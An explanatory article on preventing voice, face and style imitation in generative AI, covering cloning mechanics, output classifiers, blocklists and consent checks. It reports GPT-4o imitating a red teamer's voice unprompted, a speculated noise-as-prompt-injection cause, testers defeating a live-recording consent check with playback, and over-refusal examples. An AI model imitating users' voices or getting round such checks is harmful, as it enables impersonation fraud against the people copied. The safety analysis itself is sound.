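# Hard Output Constraints and Trained Refusals for Voices, Faces and Styles in Generative AI

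## What is identity-sensitive generation, and how can it be restricted?

A generative model is a program that has learned from a very large number of examples to produce new text, images or sound. Identity-sensitive generation is output from such a model that people would recognise as a particular person, or attribute to one. In what engineers call voice cloning, a speech model uses a short recording of a person to produce new sentences in their voice. An image or video model can put a real person's face into a scene that never happened, using a photograph or, if the person is famous enough, only their name. An image model can also imitate the style of a living artist. People would still associate the picture with that artist, even though it copies no single work and shows nobody's likeness.

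Whether such output is acceptable depends mostly on whose identity it uses and whether that person agreed. For example, an actor may sell the use of their voice, but a fraudster may use the same software to imitate a victim's relative on the phone. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for a model that takes in and produces speech directly, warns that voice generation could make impersonation fraud and the spread of false information easier. Some banks let customers verify their identity by voice, and OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) lists ending this practice among the company's goals. A filter for imitation needs something to compare the output with and some record of who has consented, whereas a filter for violent language can work from the words alone.

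### How a speech model represents a voice

Digital sound is a long list of numbers, 24,000 for every second in many speech systems. Language models predict one small piece at a time, so a list this long is awkward for them, and developers often shorten it with a speech codec. This is a pair of neural networks: an encoder that turns sound into codes and a decoder that turns codes back into sound. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a speech model from the company Mistral whose codec turns each second of speech into 12.5 frames of 37 codes. One code in each frame has 8,192 possible values and mainly represents the words; the other 36 have 21 possible values each and carry the remaining detail of the sound. Ten seconds of speech therefore shrink from 240,000 numbers to 4,625 codes. The speech model generates new codes of the same kind, and the decoder turns them into sound.

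Most codecs have no separate code for the voice. Developers train them to reproduce sound faithfully, and *What Makes Codec Tokens Effective for Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) explains that the words, the speaker's characteristics and the intonation generally end up in one shared representation. *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) plotted how SpeechTokenizer, a codec that describes each moment of sound on several levels, encoded 720 utterances by 24 speakers. Recordings of the same person barely clustered on the first level, clustered strongly on the fourth, and clustered more loosely on the last. A developer could not lock the voice in a codec like this by freezing a single code and leaving the rest free.

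The model also needs a signal for which voice to produce, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confucius4-TTS*, sort the existing designs into three groups. One group treats cloning as continuation: the codes of a reference recording go in first, along with its transcript and the new text, and the model carries on from there. VALL-E, the system that established this design, came with *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023). Its developers trained it to maximise

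p(C | x, C′)

where C is the codes of the speech to be produced, x is the sequence of speech sounds in the text, and C′ is the codes of a recording of the speaker, which need last only three seconds when the system is in use. The likeliest continuation of a recording of one person is more speech from that person, so the clone falls out of ordinary prediction.

Other systems use a separate network to convert the recording into a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers designed to be similar for different recordings of the same person. Wang and colleagues' own model does this by default. Mistral's model keeps the recording as codes but doesn't need a transcript of it. The model's context, the input it uses during generation, contains 3 to 30 seconds of reference speech followed by the text to be spoken.

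All of these designs take the speaker as an input alongside the text, and the model learns to use that input during training. Wang and colleagues used about 500,000 hours of speech in 14 languages, arranged in pairs of different recordings of the same speaker, with one as the reference and the other as the target. With so many speakers, the model can reduce its error only by learning to take the voice from whatever reference it receives. It can then do the same for people who were never in the training data.

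This is why a model that can speak in any preset voice (one the developer chose, usually recorded by a paid actor) can usually speak in others too. OpenAI's Voice Engine is the clearest case. In November 2023 the company released a text-to-speech service with six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. OpenAI did not adjust the model to any of the six. A 15-second sample from anyone else would have worked too, and the only thing that kept the public product from being a cloning tool was that customers had no way to supply one.

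Presets can also be trained into the model itself. In *LeanTTS*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a very small speech model with eight speaker tags, each learned from roughly 300 hours of Mandarin and 300 hours of English. Each tag produces its voice without a recording. The model can still clone unfamiliar voices from a recording, because training the tags left that ability intact. Many compact speech systems, by contrast, learn one fixed voice and have no input for supplying another, but the large models behind current voice products are not of that type.

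### Where a restriction can sit

To prevent imitation, a developer can act on what goes into the model, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its learned behaviour, or what comes out.

OpenAI, for example, restricts its GPT-Live voice models by controlling their inputs. When the models arrived in ChatGPT in July 2026, users could choose among nine predefined voices, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). In September the company offered one of the same models, GPT-Live-1, to software developers, and its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* advertised custom voices. Only eligible customers can create custom voices from a recording. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the speaker has to record a fixed sentence of consent and provide a separate sample of no more than a minute, which the service rejects if the speakers do not match.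 An organisation can create at most 20 such voices. GPT-Live-1 can therefore take on a new voice from a short recording, but ChatGPT and the developer service differ in who may supply that recording.

Developers can restrict inputs more severely by withholding a component. If a voice-cloning model depends on a codec encoder that the developer does not release, users lack the tool that converts a new recording into codes the model can read.

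Changes to the weights aim to remove the ability itself. The simplest approach is to train the model on a single speaker. Unlearning is more selective. It changes a trained model so that it can no longer produce a chosen person, style or concept. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests unlearning on individual speakers. When given a recording of an unlearned speaker, the model responds in a random other voice. Deleting that speaker's recordings from the training data would not be enough, because this kind of model can copy voices it never trained on.

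A third option leaves the ability in place and trains the model to decline requests to use it. Developers do this in post-training, a later phase in which the model learns from example requests paired with the replies they want. For the related problem of speaker identification, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to decline to identify a speaker in a recording from the voice alone, but still to attribute a famous quotation to Abraham Lincoln.

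The remaining place to apply a restriction is at the output. An output classifier is a separate model that examines what the main model has produced and blocks it if it breaks a rule. GPT-4o's classifier runs while the model generates speech, and the system stops the output if the speaker does not match the preset voice in use.

A hard output constraint is a limit enforced by the system around the model, or by what the model is built to accept, regardless of what the model tends to do. Examples include voice menus, consent checks, missing encoders and output classifiers. A trained refusal is a learned tendency of the model to decline a kind of request. Unlearning doesn't fit either definition well. If unlearning really removes the ability, it has the effect of a hard constraint. But Kim and colleagues' model learned to respond to certain voices with a different one, which is a learned tendency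 but not a refusal.

The distinction between a model's own refusals and system-level safeguards matters for testing as well as for design. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the company had red teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) try impersonation and other misuse with every system-level safeguard switched off. Any resistance they met therefore came from the model alone, which a test of the finished product could not have shown.

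### Lists, thresholds and errors

Every restriction on identity contains an explicit or implicit list. An allowlist names the only identities permitted, and a blocklist names the only ones forbidden. A voice assistant with an allowlist of nine voices blocks every other voice, including that of the user's neighbour, whom a blocklist of nine politicians would not protect. Preset voices form an allowlist, and OpenAI's consent procedure adds entries to it one at a time. The speakers whom Kim and colleagues made their model forget form a blocklist inside the weights. Allowlists protect the many people the developer has never heard of, who are the majority, but they also exclude many harmless voices.

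To apply either list to finished speech, a system has to judge whether two recordings come from the same person. The usual method computes a speaker embedding for each and takes the cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers a and b point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the short lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same. The developer then picks a threshold. Under an allowlist, the system blocks speech whose similarity to the chosen preset is below the threshold, and under a blocklist, it blocks speech whose similarity to a forbidden voice is above it.

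Speech researchers use the same measure to score clones, and their figures show how much the choice of threshold matters. On an English test, Lu and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.483 between clones from their small model, LeanTTS, and the people cloned, against 0.766 for its preset voices. They list 0.720 for clones from CosyVoice 3, a model roughly a hundred times larger. A blocklist with a threshold of 0.6 would catch the average CosyVoice 3 clone and miss the average LeanTTS clone, though both are attempts to copy a person. A lower threshold would catch more of the poor clones, but also more voices that just happen to sound similar.

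A classifier's precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and its recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it flags. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 replies are in a forbidden voice, and a classifier flags 25 replies, 19 of them correctly. Its precision is 19/25, or 0.76, and its recall is 19/20, or 0.95. The six replies it blocked by mistake are cases of over-refusal, which means declining or blocking something the rules allow. A model can also over-refuse without a classifier, for instance by declining to read a bedtime story in "a grandfather's voice" because the request resembles one to imitate a particular person.

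"Hard" is therefore a matter of degree. A missing encoder has no error rate, but it protects only until someone supplies a replacement. A consent check compares two voices and will sometimes get it wrong. An output classifier is a learned model with a chosen threshold, and even GPT-4o's, which missed nothing in OpenAI's own tests, raised some false alarms. But the classifier is independent of the main model, so a user who talks the main model out of a refusal still has to get past a second model that judges the sound of the result.

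Limiting a model to preset voices can also be a weaker restriction than it looks. GPT-4o was capable of producing other voices. To keep it to the preset, OpenAI placed a sample of the chosen voice in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation, and trained the model on ideal replies in that voice. The classifier was a backup for when this training failed. During testing, the model occasionally answered people in an imitation of their own voice.

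## Why do speech models sometimes imitate the user without being asked?

### The GPT-4o incident

The best-known case of unprompted imitation comes from OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o. Between early March and late June 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of the model. In a recording that OpenAI published with the system card, the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's. Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature, now I'm terrified* describes the clip as switching suddenly, mid-answer, from a male voice to a copy of the user's.

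OpenAI called such instances "rare" but gave no count, so outsiders cannot tell whether they occur in one conversation in a thousand or one in a million. For most of its evaluations, OpenAI converted written test questions into speech with Voice Engine, played them to GPT-4o, and scored only the words of the answer, so a correct answer in the wrong voice would have passed. Only a few tests examined the sound itself. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic questions might not represent the background noise and overlapping speech of real use.

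OpenAI linked some of the instances to short, often inaudible messages from the user, in a footnote found in the web version of the card but not in the PDF. People send such messages by accident when they cough or use the voice mode hands-free in a noisy car. OpenAI added that live voice conversations involve more turns than typed ones, and these turns are more often cut short or malformed.

OpenAI offers only a correlation, which covers some of the cases and doesn't explain why a cough should lead to a cloned voice. *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests*, an article on the German technology news site heise, points out that the company gave no reason for the imitation in the published clip. The article also reports another outlet's guess that background noise had acted like a prompt injection, an input that overrides the developer's instructions, and made the model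 drop the preset voice and copy the user's. OpenAI has not confirmed this guess, but it fits the company's anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened GPT-4o's safety behaviour in general.

### How a conversation can work like a cloning prompt

Much of the mechanism follows from what OpenAI has published about GPT-4o's design. The model is autoregressive, meaning it generates output piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything already in the context. A single neural network handles all inputs and outputs, including sound. When a voice conversation begins, the context holds the system message, which includes a sample of the preset voice. The user's speech and the model's replies are then added in turn. After one exchange, the context contains recordings of two people, the user and the actor who recorded the preset voice.

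A voice-cloning system such as VALL-E receives almost the same input, except that it has one person's recording to continue and a conversation offers two. The model's prediction can be written as a sum over the possible speakers s:

p(next sound | context) = Σₛ p(s | context) × p(next sound | s, context)

The formula separates two things the model has learned, though the model doesn't necessarily calculate the two terms separately. The term p(next sound | s, context) represents the ability to sound like a given person, and p(s | context) represents the choice of which person to sound like.

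Post-training mainly affects which voice the model is likely to use. OpenAI used the preset voice for the ideal replies in all of its post-training audio, and each of these examples makes that voice more likely in similar contexts. With enough examples, its probability in an ordinary conversation should come close to 1, but nothing in this procedure reduces the probability of the user's voice to exactly zero. The model also keeps its ability to clone voices. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's preset voices as a use of the model's ability to generate a voice from a short clip, so the product depends on the same ability that makes unrequested imitation possible.

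The next step, from a cough to a cloned voice, is inference. Post-training data probably contained few turns that consisted of a cough or half a word, and a model's behaviour is less predictable on inputs unlike its training examples. Two different errors could then produce the user's voice:

- The model treats the user's turn as unfinished and continues it, so that it speaks the user's next words as well as using their voice.
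- The model answers as the assistant, but takes its voice from the most recent speech in the context instead of from the sample in the system message.

OpenAI's caption for the clip describes the model as "continuing the sentence", which suggests the first error, but Laptop Mag describes a switch in mid-answer, which suggests the second. One short clip is not enough to show which error occurred, and OpenAI has not published the others. Still, the company's own wording supports the general account. The clips it used to test its output classifier included some in which the model "used a voice from the prompt as part of its completion".

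Autoregression also makes the error persist. Once the model has produced a fraction of a second of audio in the user's voice, that audio becomes part of the context and makes the model more likely to continue in that voice.

Even a rare error will occur regularly in a popular product. Suppose the model picks the wrong voice in one turn out of 100,000, and a service handles a million conversations a day with 20 turns each. The service would produce 200 imitations a day, but a tester who tried 1,000 turns would have only about a 1% chance of hearing one.

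Some designs separate the two speakers more clearly. Moshi, an open model that can listen while it talks, works on three parallel streams: the user's audio, the text of its own reply and its own audio (*RetroThinker*, 2026). Every 80 milliseconds, the network reads all three streams and predicts the next piece of its own text and audio. Because each speaker's audio always has its own stream, the model should be less likely to mistake the user's turn for its own.

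The user's voice still enters the network. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) treats this as a privacy problem, because the model's internal states may reveal who is speaking regardless of what the person says. The model could also use this information to clone the user's voice. In 100 hours of test conversations between Moshi and a synthetic partner, 133 of 10,382 segments of Moshi's speech (1.3%) had a speaker embedding closer to the partner's voice than to Moshi's own. The share did not grow over the first 45 seconds. Some of these segments may be measurement errors, and a segment can be closer to the partner's voice without being a convincing copy. Moshi's protection, much like GPT-4o's, was a consistent voice during post-training, and it worked almost all of the time.

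### Drift away from a preset voice

A model can also lose its preset voice without taking on the user's. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (Chen, 2026) measured this in Qwen3-Omni, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which means anyone can download and alter its parameters. One component, the Thinker, writes the answer as text, and another, the Talker, turns that text and the Thinker's internal states into audio codes. Those states carry information about the question as well as the answer, so a spoken question can affect the Talker differently from a typed one.

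Alibaba did not release the encoder needed to train new voices, but Chen identified a public one that could be used instead. Chen then taught the Talker two new voices, a Chinese woman's and an English woman's, from about 23 minutes of recorded sentences each. Chen used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In every training example, the model read a written sentence aloud. Chen then merged the new weights into the full model and asked it 20 questions in each language, first as text and then as speech.

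The model answered typed questions in both languages, and spoken Chinese questions, in the right voice, but its English voice drifted when it answered spoken English questions. Chen compared each answer with the average speaker embedding of the same voice's answers to typed questions, and the similarity fell from 0.995 to 0.81. For the preset voice Aiden, it fell to 0.74. The training had also changed the presets, so Aiden now spoke in the new English voice. The original Qwen3-Omni kept Aiden's voice on the same spoken questions, with a similarity of 0.994, so the drift came from the additional training.

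The drifted answers had a similarity of 0.97 to the voice of the Chinese woman, which Chen had trained alongside the English one. This is drift from one trained voice to another, and Chen does not describe it as imitation of the questioner. The scores alone do not quite rule out imitation, because the spoken questions were synthetic speech in one of Qwen3-Omni's preset voices, and the similarity software barely distinguished the Chinese woman from the preset Chelsie. If the questions were in Chelsie's voice, drift and imitation would have produced much the same scores.

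According to Chen, the model had learned to choose the voice more by the language of the prompt than by the speaker label. Each language had only one speaker, so the language and the label matched the same voice in every training example, and nothing in training favoured the label. This doesn't fully explain why the model would answer a question in English in the Chinese voice. But the model had never been trained to answer spoken questions in the new voices, so its training did little to determine which voice it would use.

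Chen tested this explanation by retraining the model with different sets of speakers and different kinds of examples. The similarity scores in the table below compare speech with the original English woman's recordings. Real recordings of a speaker score between 0.953 and 0.970.

| Speakers per language | Training | English voices on spoken questions |
|---|---|---|
| One woman | Reading aloud, 400 steps per speaker | Drift: 59 of 60 answers are closest to the Chinese woman |
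| One woman | Reading aloud, two or four times as many steps | Still drift |
| One woman and one man | Reading aloud | The woman's voice drifts (0.864), the man's does not |
| One woman and one man | Half of the examples include spoken questions in the same language | No drift (0.988) |
| Two women and two men | Reading aloud, 200 steps per speaker | Both women's voices drift (0.804), the men's do not |
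| Two women and two men | Reading aloud, 400 steps per speaker | No drift (0.983) |

Adding a second woman in each language to the training data helped, because the model could no longer infer the voice from the language and the speaker's gender and had to use the label. Each speaker also needed enough training, since the voice still drifted when the model trained on the same eight speakers for half as many steps. Training for four times as many steps on the narrower set of examples did not help, and it made the speech worse, with error rates of 15% to 22% when speech recognition software transcribed it.

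Adding spoken questions to the training data stopped the drift when each language had a woman and a man as speakers, but when each language had only one speaker, the English voice began to drift on typed questions and when reading aloud as well. In an earlier attempt, Chen had paired spoken questions with answers at random across the two languages, and the English answers switched between the two voices in every condition.

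These are small experiments on one model, with 20 questions per language and no human listeners. They also cannot show whether gender itself matters, because Chen started the women's voices from one preset and the men's from another. But they show that a preset voice that is stable in one kind of conversation can fail in another, and that the range of training examples determines where it fails. GPT-4o's coughs and half-finished turns may be a case of the same problem, although GPT-4o took the wrong voice from the conversation, whereas Chen's model had learned it in training.

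### Reports from later systems

A brief search of the web and recent research papers found no report of a voice system from 2025 or 2026 imitating its user. The search did not cover developer forums or news archives, where such incidents might well appear first. Companies also have little reason to publish recordings of failures that their filters stop, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that newer models no longer imitate users.

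Speech models can also lose an assigned voice or speaking style as a conversation gets longer. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes an open model that keeps one continuous context throughout a conversation. When the model copies an unfamiliar voice from a sample, similarity to that voice falls from 0.757 in the first turn to 0.685 in longer contexts. The developers attribute the decline mainly to the use of an unfamiliar voice, not to a general loss of quality over time. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), researchers told speech models to keep a certain style, such as a sad tone, throughout a conversation. Most models followed the instruction best in the first turn and less and less in later ones.

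Both results suggest that information given at the start of a conversation influences a model somewhat less as the context grows, though neither involves copying the user. GPT-4o received its preset voice at the start of the conversation. Post-training on its preset voices also helped it keep to them, and a model that knows a voice only from a sample lacks that help.

### Why a refusal does not apply

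A trained refusal depends on a request, such as a user asking GPT-4o to speak in their voice. The red teamer in OpenAI's clip had made no such request, and a driver who coughs has not asked for anything. Better refusal training would not fix these cases because the error is in how the reply sounds, and the model could use the user's voice even while saying that it can't imitate people.

A text filter would also miss the problem. OpenAI runs a moderation model over transcripts of what the user and GPT-4o say, but the transcript is the same whichever voice GPT-4o uses.

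Training can still make unprompted imitation rarer. The ideal replies in GPT-4o's post-training and the additional speakers in Chen's experiments both made the models more likely to use the right voice, without teaching them to decline anything. OpenAI did not consider this sufficient. It wrote that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model", and it relied on its output classifier to end conversations where this happened. The classifier doesn't depend on a user request, so it can catch a copy of the user's voice and a drift to another speaker's voice in the same way.

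## How does a check on the output voice work, and how accurate is it?

OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4o's output classifier, but such a check can work like speaker verification, the technology behind voice logins at banks. It needs only the reply's audio and a sample of the voice the reply should have.

### From a few seconds of audio to a decision

Before a conversation starts, the system computes a speaker embedding p from recordings of the preset voice. When the model begins to speak, the system takes a window of the audio, perhaps two seconds long, and computes an embedding w in the same way. It then calculates s, the cosine similarity of p and w. If s is below a threshold t, the system stops the audio. Otherwise it moves the window forward, perhaps by a second, and repeats the comparison until the model finishes speaking.

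The check raises a false alarm if the model is using the right voice but s falls below t, and it misses a deviation if the model is using the wrong voice but s stays at t or above. The false-alarm rate f is the share of correct speech that the check blocks, and the miss rate m is the share of deviations that it lets through, so recall is 1 − m. A higher threshold lowers m and raises f. According to its documentation, one of Microsoft's speaker-verification services gives scores from 0 to 1 and accepts a speaker at 0.5 or above, but Microsoft advises customers to experiment with their own recordings and choose their own threshold.

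A longer window bases the embedding on more speech but slows the system's reaction. GPT-4o answers in 320 milliseconds on average, so waiting to fill a one-second window before playing any speech would more than quadruple the delay. If the system plays the speech immediately, the user hears any wrong voice until the check catches it. A model that generates speech faster than it plays can avoid part of this problem, because the system can check speech before the user hears it.

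### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's classifier on three kinds of deviation: speech in its other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and various recordings of human speakers. Because the other presets counted as deviations, the classifier should also stop the model from drifting between preset voices. Over a conversation, its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, and its recall was 1.0 in both. The company wrote that the system "catches 100% of meaningful deviations from the system voice" and judged the remaining risk to be minimal.

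The system card doesn't define "meaningful" or give the number of clips, the share that were deviations, or the threshold. A slight drift that the classifier let through may or may not have counted as a miss.

OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that the check may disconnect more conversations than necessary when people are not speaking English. For every 100 deviations caught, the precision of 0.96 in English means about 4.2 false alarms, while the precision of 0.95 in other languages means about 5.3, roughly a quarter more. The 0.95 figure pools all languages other than English, so precision could be much lower in some of them. OpenAI does not give a cause. One possibility is that a speaker's embedding shifts slightly when the same voice switches language, which would make a threshold tuned on English too strict for other languages.

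These figures are from August 2024 and describe GPT-4o, so they may not hold for the newer GPT-Live. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says that GPT-Live also has safeguards against imitating real people, and that its built-in safeguards can act while the model is speaking.

### What the figures would mean in everyday use

Precision depends on how common deviations are as well as on the classifier. If a share d of all conversations contains a deviation, then

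precision = d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

Deviations are presumably much rarer in everyday use than in OpenAI's test set, so the precision there would be lower too. How much lower depends on the share of deviations in the test set, which I assume here was half. For every 100 deviations, all of which the classifier caught, there were then 100 normal conversations and 4.2 false alarms, which is a false-alarm rate of about 4.2%. If one real conversation in 1,000 contains a deviation, the classifier would correctly stop one conversation in 1,000 and wrongly stop about 42, for a precision of about 2.3%.

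The result changes a great deal with the assumption, as the table shows for the English precision of 0.96.

| Assumed share of deviations in the test set | False-alarm rate | Justified cut-offs if 1 conversation in 1,000 deviates | Justified cut-offs if 1 in 100,000 deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.46% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 70% | 2.3% |

The first row is probably too pessimistic, because users would have noticed a product that cut off one conversation in 24. But even in the last row, most cut-offs would be mistakes if deviations were as rare as one in 100,000. A developer might still accept that, because a false alarm interrupts a conversation, whereas a miss means the product has spoken in someone's voice without permission.

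A streaming check also makes many decisions in each conversation, and any one of them can end it. With one window per second, five minutes of speech from the model produces 300 windows. If the false-alarm rate per window is only 0.01% and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

To cut off at most one good conversation in 1,000, the check must raise no more than one false alarm in about 300,000 windows. The errors are not independent, because a laugh or a whispered sentence can affect several windows in a row. The false alarms therefore fall in fewer conversations, and the true share of good conversations cut off is below 3%. Another remedy is to stop the audio only after two low scores in a row. This would almost eliminate false alarms from independent errors, but it would prevent fewer of those caused by a long laugh, and a wrong voice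 would play for an extra second.

The perfect recall also has a margin of error. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when m is roughly 3/n, so after n tests without a miss, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 100 test clips, the classifier could still miss 3% of deviations, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clips. At a service that produced 200 imitations a day, a 3% miss rate would let six through. The calculation also assumes that deviations in real use resemble those in the test, and a complete change of speaker is probably easier to catch than a partial one.

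### How well can software detect a change of speaker?

Academic tests, which publish their data and thresholds, report much weaker results. *SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) used 606 English dialogues from television, business meetings and collections of everyday and synthetic conversation, each with five turns by the speaker under test. It included three versions of every dialogue, 1,818 in all: the original, one with a single turn converted by software to a voice of the opposite gender, and one with that same turn converted to a similar-sounding speaker. Twelve audio-language models, which take in sound and answer questions about it in words, and six embedding-based methods then judged whether all five turns came from the same person.

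The main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of original dialogues accepted and the share of altered dialogues caught. Guessing gives 50%. The best audio-language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 64.7%, and the best embedding method, which compares the turns with one another, reached 64.9%. The table also includes two methods that compare each turn with a reference recording, as a check against a preset would. ECAPA and WavLM are the networks that compute the embeddings.

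| Method | Original dialogues accepted | Gender switches caught | Similar speakers caught | Closest of three voices identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference, ECAPA | 8.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% | 91.0% |
| Comparison with reference, WavLM | 79.3% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 82.8% |
| Comparison between turns, WavLM | 91.8% | 38.4% | 37.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.9% | 71.6% | 39.3% | 81.5% |
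| GPT-4o-audio | 72.9% | 32.8% | 29.5% | 40.7% |

The first two methods used the same threshold, 0.4, and failed in opposite directions because the two networks score on different scales. With ECAPA, the check rejected more than nine out of ten correct dialogues, partly because one low score among the five turns was enough to reject a dialogue. If the errors were independent, 61% of the individual turns would have passed. ECAPA was right 91% of the time when picking the closest match to the speaker from three candidates, which suggests that the embeddings held most of the necessary information and the threshold was poorly set.

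When Lee and colleagues added the other speakers' lines as text, most of the audio-language models began to accept almost any dialogue that read naturally. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite caught 70.3% of the gender switches from sound alone, but only 3.3% with the text added. A developer who uses such a model as a voice check should therefore give it only the sound. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Longer clips helped all three models on which the researchers measured the effect of clip length, which supports using a longer window despite the delay.

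Gradual changes in a voice pose a different problem, because neighbouring windows may sound almost alike. For *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 128 clips of 9 to 40 seconds. The speaker stayed the same in 64 clips, though the researchers altered the speed or pitch or added noise in half of these. The speaker changed in the other 64, abruptly in half and through a slow cross-fade in the rest. The researchers divided each clip into three segments and flagged the clip if the similarity between either pair of neighbouring segments fell below 0.90.

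This rule's F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), was 0.62, worse than the 0.67 that flagging every clip would have scored. Some clips with a single speaker had similarities as low as 0.77, while the lowest for a clip with a change was 0.80, so a threshold low enough to avoid every false alarm would have missed every change.

The researchers then gave the similarity scores to language models as plain numbers, and GPT-4o's judgements reached an F1 of 0.91. The researchers credit the gain to the models' reasoning. Much of it may instead come from a better threshold, since GPT-4o received only two numbers per clip and the paper lists a threshold of 0.96 alongside GPT-4o's result.

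Huang and colleagues also derive a limit on how often a threshold rule can be wrong:

P(error) ≤ 4 exp(−Δ² / 2σ²)

Here σ measures how much the similarity scores vary. Δ is the distance from the threshold to the nearer of two average scores, one for pairs of segments from the same speaker and one for pairs from different speakers. The formula also requires extreme scores to be about as rare as in a normal distribution. If Δ is twice σ, the limit is 54%, which is almost useless. If Δ is four times σ, the limit is 0.13%.

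This helps explain how OpenAI's classifier could do so much better than the methods in these papers. It has to recognise one voice at a time from a short list chosen by OpenAI, which can record each voice for as long as it likes and give each its own threshold. The model's speech also reaches the classifier directly, without the noise of a television soundtrack or a meeting room. All of this reduces σ. In Chen's experiments with Qwen3-Omni, the drifted answers scored far enough below the correct ones to leave plenty of room for a threshold between them. OpenAI's perfect recall is therefore plausible for clear changes of speaker, but there is much less reason to expect it for gradual drift.

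### One known voice or a list of protected people

A service that lets customers bring their own voices can keep a blocklist of people whose voices nobody may clone, because it can't compare every output with a few presets. In 2024 a political consultant and a magician used software from ElevenLabs to clone Joe Biden's voice for calls that discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the nonprofit product tester Consumer Reports, recounts the case. Consumer Reports recommends that companies detect and prevent unauthorised clones of influential people.

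ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes "No Go Voices", a safeguard that compares recordings that customers upload for cloning with a list of voices. The list covers public officials, political candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people, and the company expands it as new elections approach. The description includes no error rates.

A blocklist is a harder problem than a preset check because every new voice has to be compared with everyone on it. Suppose that the chance of wrongly matching an innocent customer with any one protected person is 0.01%. With 1,000 people on the list, and independent errors, the service would wrongly block

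1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

of its customers. To keep this to 0.1%, each comparison could produce only one false match in a million. The service would need a very high threshold, and more recordings of the protected people would then get through. A preset check makes a single comparison per window, however many voices the menu offers.

Screening uploads has two advantages over checking the output. The uploaded sample is usually a genuine recording, which resembles the person more closely than many clones do. The service can also take longer to decide, since a false alarm delays a new customer but doesn't interrupt a conversation. But screening uploads doesn't check the voice the model produces. It can also block a customer who has every right to clone their own voice but happens to sound like a celebrity.

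### Adding a voice through recorded consent

No blocklist can include every private individual, so some services require proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning. They usually use speech recognition to confirm that the speaker read the required words, and compare voice embeddings to confirm that the voice matches the sample to be cloned.

The required words differ between services. OpenAI uses a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, and rejects any recording that departs from it. For GPT-Live, the sample must contain at least five seconds of speech, not counting silence. Microsoft's personal voice feature requires speakers to state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, which makes the recording harder to reuse for a different company. ElevenLabs' "Voice CAPTCHA" generates a new script each time, records the user reading it live, and compares that recording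 with the uploaded sample. An old interview or podcast is very unlikely to contain the required words.

Matching voices do not prove that a living person gave consent. Microsoft warns that its speaker-verification service is not meant to distinguish a live speaker from a recording or an imitation, and a clone made with another product can read any script. The check also rejects some honest customers. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice Clone (PVC)?* tells customers who have used up their attempts to wait 24 hours or contact support. It advises them to match the speaking style and sound of the original recordings, which suggests that a different microphone or a noisy room can make the right person fail.

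Once a voice has passed, it can serve as the reference for an output check, just as a preset does.

Any customer of OpenAI's developer service can also create a voice without a recording, by describing traits such as its age, accent, pitch and roughness. Each organisation can save up to 100 of these voices for use with GPT-Live. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, but a description can fit a real person without naming them. A consent check can't catch this, because the voice has no source speaker. Only comparing the finished voice with a blocklist could catch a close resemblance, and OpenAI's guide for developers doesn't mention such a comparison.

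### Tests by consumer groups

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio, without any sign of the speaker's consent. They succeeded easily with four products, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. According to Brookman, these companies only required users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

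The other two had technical checks. Resemble AI required the user to record audio in real time, but the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer, NBC Miami reported. Descript required a specific consent statement, which was somewhat effective. The test was too small to measure error rates, but it showed that most of the companies had no technical check.

ElevenLabs has since publicly described both Voice CAPTCHA and its blocklist. In its 2026 account, the company doesn't specify which of its cloning products use Voice CAPTCHA, so it is unclear whether the researchers' method would still work on ElevenLabs.

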